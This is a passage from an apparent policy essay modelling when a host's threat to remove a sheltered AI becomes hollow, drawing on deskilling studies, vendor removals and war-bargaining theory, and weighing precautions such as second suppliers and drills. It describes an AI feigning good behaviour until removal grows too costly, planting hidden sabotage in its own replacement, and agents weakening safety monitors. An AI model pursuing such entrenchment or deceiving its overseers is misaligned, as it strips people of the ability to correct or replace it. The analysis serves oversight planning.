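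The two figures may agree by coincidence, since they concern different companies and one comes from a hypothetical question. But losses of this size would only return a company to roughly the pace it had before its agents became so useful. Whether it could accept that pace depends on its competitors, because it would fall behind if they kept their agents. A state that sheltered an AI to get ahead of its rivals would have the same problem.

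People also seem to be helping one another less. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Posts to a main internal support channel fell too. The helpers still work there, so the company could restart the sessions next week. But they now hear about fewer new faults, and in a few years the agents might understand those faults better than any of the staff.

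*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Use elsewhere is lower and uneven, but the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though some of that increase may come from more expensive models. Use can grow this quickly, but an office takes years to lose the people who know the work through retirements and unfilled vacancies. Dependence therefore probably lags well behind use, which gives a host some time to notice it.

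### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. During a trial, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined how well the doctors did on their own on the days without AI.

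In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after they had got used to it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients on days without AI. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

The drop might have causes other than AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The link with AI held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that seasonal changes or an existing trend could explain the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less serious growths.

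A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), removed the AI completely and found no significant loss.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, before, during and after AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
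| Before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After the AI had gone |

The last row may explain the difference. Doctors who use AI on some days might look less carefully on the days without it, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss could be temporary for this reason. Their results for the experienced doctors also make a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. But those doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about any one of them.

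The Norwegian result is encouraging for a host, but it covers only the easy case. In both countries, the doctors still held the camera and made every decision. Neither study tested people who had handed over the whole job for years, or trainees who had never done it alone. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began.

If doctors do lose skill while using AI, removing it later does more harm. The Polish study cites 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average, though studies of everyday practice have often found less. If a clinic gained 8 points from AI while its doctors' unaided rate fell by 6, switching the AI off after a few years would lower its detection rate by 14 points, compared with 8 at the start.

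### Switching it off to find out

The most direct test of dependence is to take the AI away for a while. An accidental outage is a poor test because staff who expect the AI back by lunchtime may wait, so output falls to nothing even if they could have done the work by hand. They then catch up in the afternoon, and the week's total looks normal. The last phase of the Norwegian trial was a better test because the doctors had to keep seeing patients.

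OpenAI has interrupted its own work on a larger scale. In July 2026 it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI was willing to stop some of its most valuable work despite a close race with its rivals, though it expected to restart soon. In August it restricted Astra, one of its newest models, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power devoted to training and experiments on Astra fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers increased their work on other models by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

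A 17 per cent rise can offset most of a 59 per cent fall only if the other models were already using nearly three times as much computing power. Astra's share was therefore about a quarter, which made it easier to replace. A ministry that had given nine-tenths of its work to one AI couldn't make up for losing it with a similar rise in its use of others. The figures also measure the computing power researchers used, not what they achieved with it. And OpenAI hadn't taken away the agents that help them work.

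A host could run such a test on purpose by making one office work without the AI for a week each year. If the office normally does $1 million of work a week and completes only 60 per cent of it, the test costs $400,000, far less than removing the AI at a cost of $1 billion. But the AI would also learn the result. A successful week would make the threat of removal more believable, while a disastrous one could show the AI that the host is unlikely to carry it out.

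### AI also makes leaving cheaper

AI also helps customers leave, because it can do much of the programming that used to make switching slow. Jarred Sumner described one example in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Claude converted it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

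AI should also be good at rewriting whole programs. The old version still works, so engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Schleswig-Holstein's permit programs, for example, would need to produce the same letters without Word. A faster rewrite wouldn't shorten the wait for certification, though.

In the customs example, replacing the AI accounts for $400 million of the $1 billion removal cost. If other models did most of the programming and reduced this to $250 million, the removal cost would fall to $850 million, and the AI could safely take only about $14 million a month instead of $17 million. The other $600 million would be harder to reduce this way, because it comes from poor service during the change and a substitute that catches less smuggling.

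A more basic problem is that the host's best engineer may be the AI it wants to remove. Asking that AI to write its own replacement would be fast and cheap, but the host would then have to trust the result. Comparing the old and new programs would catch ordinary mistakes, but not a hidden instruction to stop working next March. The worry also applies to AIs that haven't escaped. In October OpenAI reported that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

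People could read the new code, but that takes away much of the speed. At 200 lines an hour, checking a program of 500,000 lines would take one person 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of work. The Decoder reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which has far more good engineers than most ministries.

A better option is to have a different model do the work. The host could rent a leading one, or download a free one if sanctions prevented that. The substitute could rewrite a database even if it were worse than the sheltered AI at planning a war. It might still struggle with some of the job. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs models for their users. A host would need that kind of code to install a substitute, though it could probably start from free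 software that others have already tested.

As with a standby system, the host would do better to start copying the systems before any dispute. Once a dispute had begun, it would be working in a hurry with an opponent inside them.

### People and records take longer

AI does much less to speed up the training of people. Staff who did the work by hand a year or two ago can probably return to it within weeks, as some Pentagon analysts did when they lost Claude and went back to Excel. New staff take much longer. In the Norwegian trial, doctors counted as experienced only after 1,000 examinations, which takes about two years at ten a week. A government with enough money, patients and teachers could train ten times as many people, but the first of them would still take about two years.

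Some of what experienced people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but have never written it down. A customs officer may notice that a shipment of furniture weighs too little without being able to explain how light is too light. New officers usually learn this by working beside someone who already knows it. Once the last of these people retires, the host can offer a high salary to bring them back, but this works only while they are alive and remember the job. Keeping a small team that still does some of the work by hand would be much cheaper.

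Records may be the hardest thing to recover. Suppose the customs AI has written 10 million import records and 2 per cent of them are false. Inspectors who check 1,000 at random should find about 20 false ones, so the government learns that roughly 200,000 are wrong, but not which ones. Checking all 10 million at 15 minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, a year's work for about 1,560 people. Most of the shipments could no longer be inspected, because the importers unpacked the containers long ago. Backups would protect the records against later tampering, but would not correct records that were false when the AI wrote them. The government would have to compare its files with those of importers and foreign ports, and some of the importers were working with the smugglers.

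## How soon would the host's threat become hollow?

Removing the customs AI would cost almost nothing in its first week, when every officer still knew the job and the old software still ran. The cost would rise as the AI took on more work and people forgot how to do it, reaching $1 billion once the service relied on it completely. The host's threat to remove the AI becomes hollow at the crossover point, when the cost of removal exceeds the harm it would prevent.

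To predict the crossover, a host would need to know how M, the months it takes to restore the service, grows the longer the AI is in use. Two of the vendor removals allow a rough guess.

### Removal time and integration time

Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, about seven and a half months before President Trump ordered Claude removed. The removal took a little over seven months, so the ratio of removal time to integration time was about one. BT chose Huawei in 2005, 15 years before the British ban, and operators then got seven and a half years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, a ratio of about one half.

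The first ratio depends heavily on the starting date. When Anthropic announced the July agreement, it said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the company had cleared the Pentagon's hurdles for classified work in late 2024. Counted from then, integration lasted about 15 months, and the ratio falls to about one half, the same as for Huawei in Britain.

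The end date is also open to argument. A week after the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had to do much of the replacing, so he was partly judging his own company's work. At the end of October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. If it hadn't, M was longer than seven months, because a service isn't restored until the substitute is adequate.

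Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when governments and companies negotiated the deadlines. Britain chose 2027 partly so that Huawei's equipment could wear out, and a government in a hurry could have finished sooner. The ratio therefore depends on how long governments were willing to wait as well as how hard the replacement was. It was far lower for Germany, which had bought gas from Moscow for about half a century and replaced most of the missing supply within one winter.

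A sheltered AI might have a higher ratio than Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. That software was still there after Claude was removed. An AI that had replaced the underlying software would probably leave more to rebuild for each month of use.

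### An illustrative calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Let s be the share of a government's work that the AI does, and let it rise evenly from 0 to 1 over 24 months, so that after t months s = t/24. Replacing the AI everywhere would cost $50 million, and all the work together is worth $100 million a month. When the host cuts the AI off, its share of the work stops and then recovers steadily over M months. In millions of dollars, the removal cost is:

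C = 50s + 100s × M/2

The host would suffer $120 million of harm if it tolerated the AI's misconduct, so its threat is believable while C is below 120. The formula leaves out retaliation and the lasting loss from a worse substitute, both of which would make the threat hollow sooner.

Start with a ratio of one, so that M equals t, the number of months since integration began. Substituting t/24 for s gives:

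C = (50/24) × (t + t²)

C reaches 120 when t + t² = 57.6, which happens at about 7.1 months.

| Months since integration began | Share of the work | Replacement | Interruption | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | $6 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 6 | 25% | $12.5 million | $75 million | $87.5 million |
| 7.1 | 30% | $15 million | $105 million | $120 million |
| 12 | 50% | $25 million | $300 million | $325 million |
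| 24 | 100% | $50 million | $1,200 million | $1,250 million |

At the crossover the AI does only 30 per cent of the government's work, and officials might still think of it as a trial.

If the ratio is one half, M equals t/2 and the equation becomes t + t²/2 = 57.6, which puts the crossover at about 9.8 months. Halving the ratio gives the host less than three extra months.

The speed of integration also matters less than one might expect. If the government integrates the AI in 12 months instead of 24, with the ratio back at one, the equation is t + t² = 28.8 and the crossover comes at about 4.9 months. Integrating twice as fast therefore brings the crossover forward by less than a third.

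The longer the AI stays, the more work the host would lose by removing it and the longer that work would take to restore, so the harm from the interruption grows with the square of time. Doubling the tolerated harm to $240 million therefore delays the crossover only from 7.1 months to 10.2. The price of the replacement hardly matters, since doubling it brings the crossover forward only to 6.7 months.

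The threat stays believable if the host keeps a tested substitute that can take over within a month. M then stays at 1 instead of growing, so the removal cost is 50s + 50s, or 100s. That is at most $100 million, even when the AI does everything.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The calculation assumes that the host cuts the AI off before the substitute is ready. If the host could keep the AI running during the change, as American carriers and the Pentagon did with their old suppliers' products, removing it would cost little more than the $50 million replacement, plus whatever harm the AI did during the changeover. The early crossover therefore depends on the host being too afraid to leave the AI running once the AI knows it will be replaced.

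In the example, M also grows from the first day, although people don't forget their jobs that quickly. If the staff could take their work back immediately at any point in the first six months, and M then grew by a month every month, the crossover would come at about 10.5 months. A host that moved its experienced staff to other work on the first day wouldn't get this delay.

The tolerated harm might not stay at $120 million either, since an AI that runs half the government can presumably do more damage than one that runs a tenth of it. Suppose the harm is 400s, so that it grows with the AI's share of the work. The host's threat is then believable while 50s + 50sM is less than 400s. The s cancels, leaving 50 + 50M < 400, so the pace of integration makes no difference in this version, and the threat becomes hollow once M passes seven months. That happens at month 7 if the ratio is one and at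 month 14 if it is one half.

The actual timeline for a particular host could be much longer or shorter. The Pentagon carried out its threat 11 months after it began using Claude Gov, which would have been past the crossover in most of these versions. The Pentagon had good substitutes and could keep Claude running in the meantime.

### The case for acting early

A host that sees the crossover coming has a reason to remove the AI beforehand, even if the AI has done nothing wrong. In the example, removal costs $87.5 million at month 6 and $325 million at month 12. By month 12 the AI could take up to $325 million from the host, and removing it would still cost more than the loss. If the host thinks the AI is more than 27 per cent likely to take the full amount, removing it at month 6 is cheaper on average. If removal also means losing work worth $100 million to the host, that likelihood would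 have to be above 58 per cent.

Both sides might prefer a deal in which the host keeps the AI and the AI promises never to exploit its position, but the AI may be unable to make that promise credible. Political scientists have studied the same problem in war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a costly fight, so a theory of war has to explain why they sometimes don't. One of Fearon's explanations is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit the declining one, but both know the guarantee "would be worthless" once the rising state is dominant.

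The AI's promise has the same weakness. At month 6 the host could punish the AI for breaking the promise, but at month 12 punishing it would do the host more harm than good. An AI that intended to keep its promise would have no way to prove it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Take two states that divide a stream of income, and suppose a war would give one of them everything but destroy a fraction d of it. The rising state's chance of winning is p today and will be p + Δ tomorrow. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight today when:

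Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the income and the rising state's chance of winning is 30 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent of the income, which is worth 56 per cent on average. If the rising state's chance is about to grow to 60 per cent, the rising state will be able to demand 48 per cent without a war. That would leave the declining state with 52 per cent, so it does better by fighting now. If the chance will grow only to 50 per cent, the demand will be 40 per cent and the declining state will keep 60, so it waits. In this example, the declining state does better by fighting now if the rising state's chance will grow by more than 25 percentage points.

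Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides gain from not fighting. Between a host and an AI, the surplus is what the arrangement produces beyond what each side could get by ending it. An AI that does extremely valuable work creates a large surplus, so its host has less reason to end the arrangement early. The most useful AIs would therefore be the least likely to face preventive removal, although removing them would also become the most damaging to their hosts.

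### Why a host might wait too long

Power may shift too slowly to set off a fight. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 model, in which one state demands territory from another and each gain makes it stronger in the next round. The stronger state chooses each demand so that its opponent is no worse off accepting than fighting. As long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, the two states never fight.

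A host could lose its position the same way. The AI takes over one more port in March and another in April, and nobody would shut down the customs service over one port. In Fearon's model both states know everything and calculate perfectly, so a host might go past the crossover even with accurate figures. The AI only has to keep the arrangement slightly better for the host than removal would be.

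The result no longer holds if power jumps. Powell's example is a mountain pass that makes whoever holds it much stronger. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the losses from war negligible compared with an endless future. When he assumes instead that war permanently destroys part of the income, only a large jump can cause a war. If war destroys 20 per cent of the income, the jump must again be about 25 percentage points.

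A host's dependence on the AI might jump when it gives the AI control of its military communications or closes the last office that still works by hand. Officials are more likely to object to a single large decision than to many small ones. The host could therefore list in advance the functions it will hand over only by a separate cabinet decision. An AI that wanted to avoid objections would ask for the same functions in pieces.

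The people in charge may also have personal reasons to wait. Powell shows that a leader may start a war that is bad for the country because winning would help him stay in office. The same reasoning can lead him to put off removing an AI even when removal would be good for the country. Suppose a ruler controls 80 per cent of the state's resources while in office and 20 per cent after losing it. The resources would be worth $100 billion if he removed the AI and $90 billion if he kept it. But removal would cause a year of bad service and lower his chance of staying in office from 70 to 50 per cent.

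- If he removes it: 100 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = $50 billion
- If he keeps it: 90 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = $55.8 billion

The host's leader keeps the AI, although the country loses $10 billion. A leader who expects to leave office soon has even less reason to accept the disruption, since most of the benefit would go to a successor.

Rivalry also makes the host's threat to expel its AI less credible. The committee in *AI 2027* kept using Agent-4 partly because a Chinese competitor was two months behind. A host that expels its AI at month 6 falls behind its rivals, so it can always find a reason to wait another month. Two rival hosts might both prefer to limit their use of such systems, but neither could be sure that the other would keep an agreement to do so. This second commitment problem makes the first one harder to solve.

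### Good behaviour before the crossover

An AI that understood all this would have a good reason to behave well at first. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states won't start wars, because peace lets their power grow. A sheltered AI that planned to eventually cheat the host would likewise do best to clear cargo honestly until the host could no longer credibly threaten to remove it.

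The host therefore learns little from a clean record, which can rule out only a careless or impatient cheat. Suppose officials think the AI is equally likely to be honest or a patient cheat, and both kinds would behave perfectly for the first seven months. After those months, the officials should still put the chance that it is a cheat at 50 per cent, but they will probably feel much safer.

Monteiro and Debs also point out that some weak but rising states went to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, and they ask why such a state might expect its situation to get worse. An AI might expect this if public models were catching up with it or if the host had started to train a replacement. It might then act before the crossover, while it still had some advantage. The host's precautions could therefore provoke the misconduct they are meant to prevent, though at a time when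 the host could still bear the consequences of responding. A host might reduce this risk by taking precautions before the AI arrives, so that the AI never has a better position to lose.

### What would delay the crossover?

A host can change the numbers in the model. The table changes one thing at a time from the basic case, which has integration over 24 months and a ratio of one. The size of each measure's effect on M is a guess.

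| Measure | Change in the model | Crossover | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.1 months | Nothing |
| Tested second supplier | M stays at one month | Never | Part of the work goes to a weaker model |
| Open formats | M grows half as fast | 9.8 months | Some performance |
| Staff who can do 40% of the AI's work by hand | The work restarts at 40% instead of zero | 9 months | Their wages, and some speed |
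| AI limited to 25% of the work | s stops at 0.25 | 8.6 months | Three-quarters of the AI's potential work |
| AI limited to 10% of the work | s stops at 0.1 | 23 months | Nine-tenths of it |

Most of these measures only slow the growth of the removal cost. The tested second supplier works much better because it stops M from growing. But for the threat to stay believable when the AI does all the work, the host must be able to restore full service within 1.4 months, or about six weeks. The Pentagon needed seven months, even with several of the world's best AI companies competing to help.

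### A second supplier

Buyers have long protected themselves by insisting that more than one company can make a product, a practice called second sourcing. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, explain why even a monopolist might agree. Customers who expect a monopolist to overcharge them later may refuse to commit to its product. Licensing a competitor makes the monopolist's promise of fair treatment believable. IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processor in its first personal computer, and Intel licensed its rival AMD to make the chip.

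That protection lasted only as long as Intel kept sharing its designs. Intel refused to share the design of its 386 processor, introduced in 1985, and AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991. By then computer makers had built so much around Intel's chips that Intel had less need to reassure them. A second supplier for a sheltered AI could fall behind in the same way. Another copy of the same AI wouldn't count as a second supplier, since both copies might have the same goals.

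The American Air Force did better by funding a second supplier. Its F-15 and F-16 fighters had relied on Pratt & Whitney engines, which had reliability problems. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in 1984 gave GE about three-quarters of the next year's order. From then on the two companies had to compete for each year's purchases. The Air Force also needed the F-16 redesigned to take either engine. A ministry would need to adapt its software in a similar way, because a second model is little use if the systems around it accept only the first.

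Paying for a second supplier can look wasteful when nothing has gone wrong. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for the F-35 fighter, saying the engine would cost almost $3 billion more to finish. Every F-35 since has used a Pratt & Whitney engine. A finance ministry would find it just as easy to cut a second AI after several years without trouble.

After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went back to using several suppliers. DW reports that the Pentagon planned to put AI from a group of companies on classified networks that handle information up to the secret level. According to Vincent, Emil Michael argued that the leading model changes every month or even every week, so relying on one could leave soldiers with an inferior product. On this view, the Pentagon gives up little by using a second supplier, because that supplier often has the better model.

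A host that wants a second model ready has to give it real work, since a system that nobody uses tends not to fit when someone needs it. The host would have chosen its AI because nothing else was as good, so the second model would do this work less well. If the host gives 20 per cent of its work to a model that does it 25 per cent less well, it loses 5 per cent of the work's value. When AI does all the government's work, worth $100 million a month, the loss is $5 million a month.

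### Exit plans and drills

Banks in the European Union already have to prepare to leave their technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must identify alternatives to any supplier that supports its critical or important functions. It must also have a documented plan for moving its data and services to another supplier or back in-house, test that plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business.

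DORA shows that regulators consider such planning practical, but it is weak evidence that the plans work. The law is new, and a bank can test much of a plan without leaving its supplier. The law also relies partly on the supplier's cooperation, because contracts must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves. A host couldn't enforce such a term against a sheltered AI, so it should plan for the AI to stop work on the first day.

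Writing the plan takes some staff time. Following it may be a greater burden, because a bank that wants to be able to leave has to avoid features that only its current supplier offers. Open formats have the same drawback, since a sheltered AI might work faster if it could store the customs records in a format of its own design, and the host would have to refuse.

Plans also go out of date. An annual drill, in which the government works without the AI for a week, can show which parts of the plan don't work, give staff practice, and replace a guess about M with a measurement, though it doesn't directly lower the removal cost. Once the AI does all the government's work, each drill would cost about $9 million if output fell to 60 per cent.

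Keeping people who can do the job by hand is useful for the same reason, although in the example it delays the crossover by only about two months. The host can fall back on them while it installs a substitute. They need real cases to stay competent, and those cases will move more slowly than the AI's, so importers whose shipments go to the manual team will probably complain.

### A limit on integration

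The simplest precaution is to limit how much work the AI does, but this works poorly on its own. If the host caps the AI's share at 25 per cent and lets its staff forget how to do that work, M keeps growing and the crossover still comes at 8.6 months. A limit works much better when something else holds M down. If removal always took seven months, as at the Pentagon, the removal cost would be 50s + 350s, or 400s, and the host could let the AI do just under 30 per cent of the work indefinitely and still be willing to remove it.

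Such a limit gives up more than 70 per cent of the advantage the host hoped to gain by taking in the AI. It would be hardest to keep when the AI was working well, because every ministry without the AI could point to the ministries that had it. A host might raise the limit only after a drill had shown that it could replace the AI in the work the AI already did.

Some hosts might decide that these precautions cost too much. Powell describes a similar choice for states, where paying for an army to deter an enemy forever may cost more than trying to eliminate the enemy once. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the example, the second supplier costs $60 million a year once the AI does all the work. Expelling the AI at month 6 would cost $87.5 million,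 about as much as paying that supplier for a year and a half. A host that expected to keep the AI for ten years would spend far more on keeping its threat believable than on removing the AI early, so the AI's work would have to be worth the difference.
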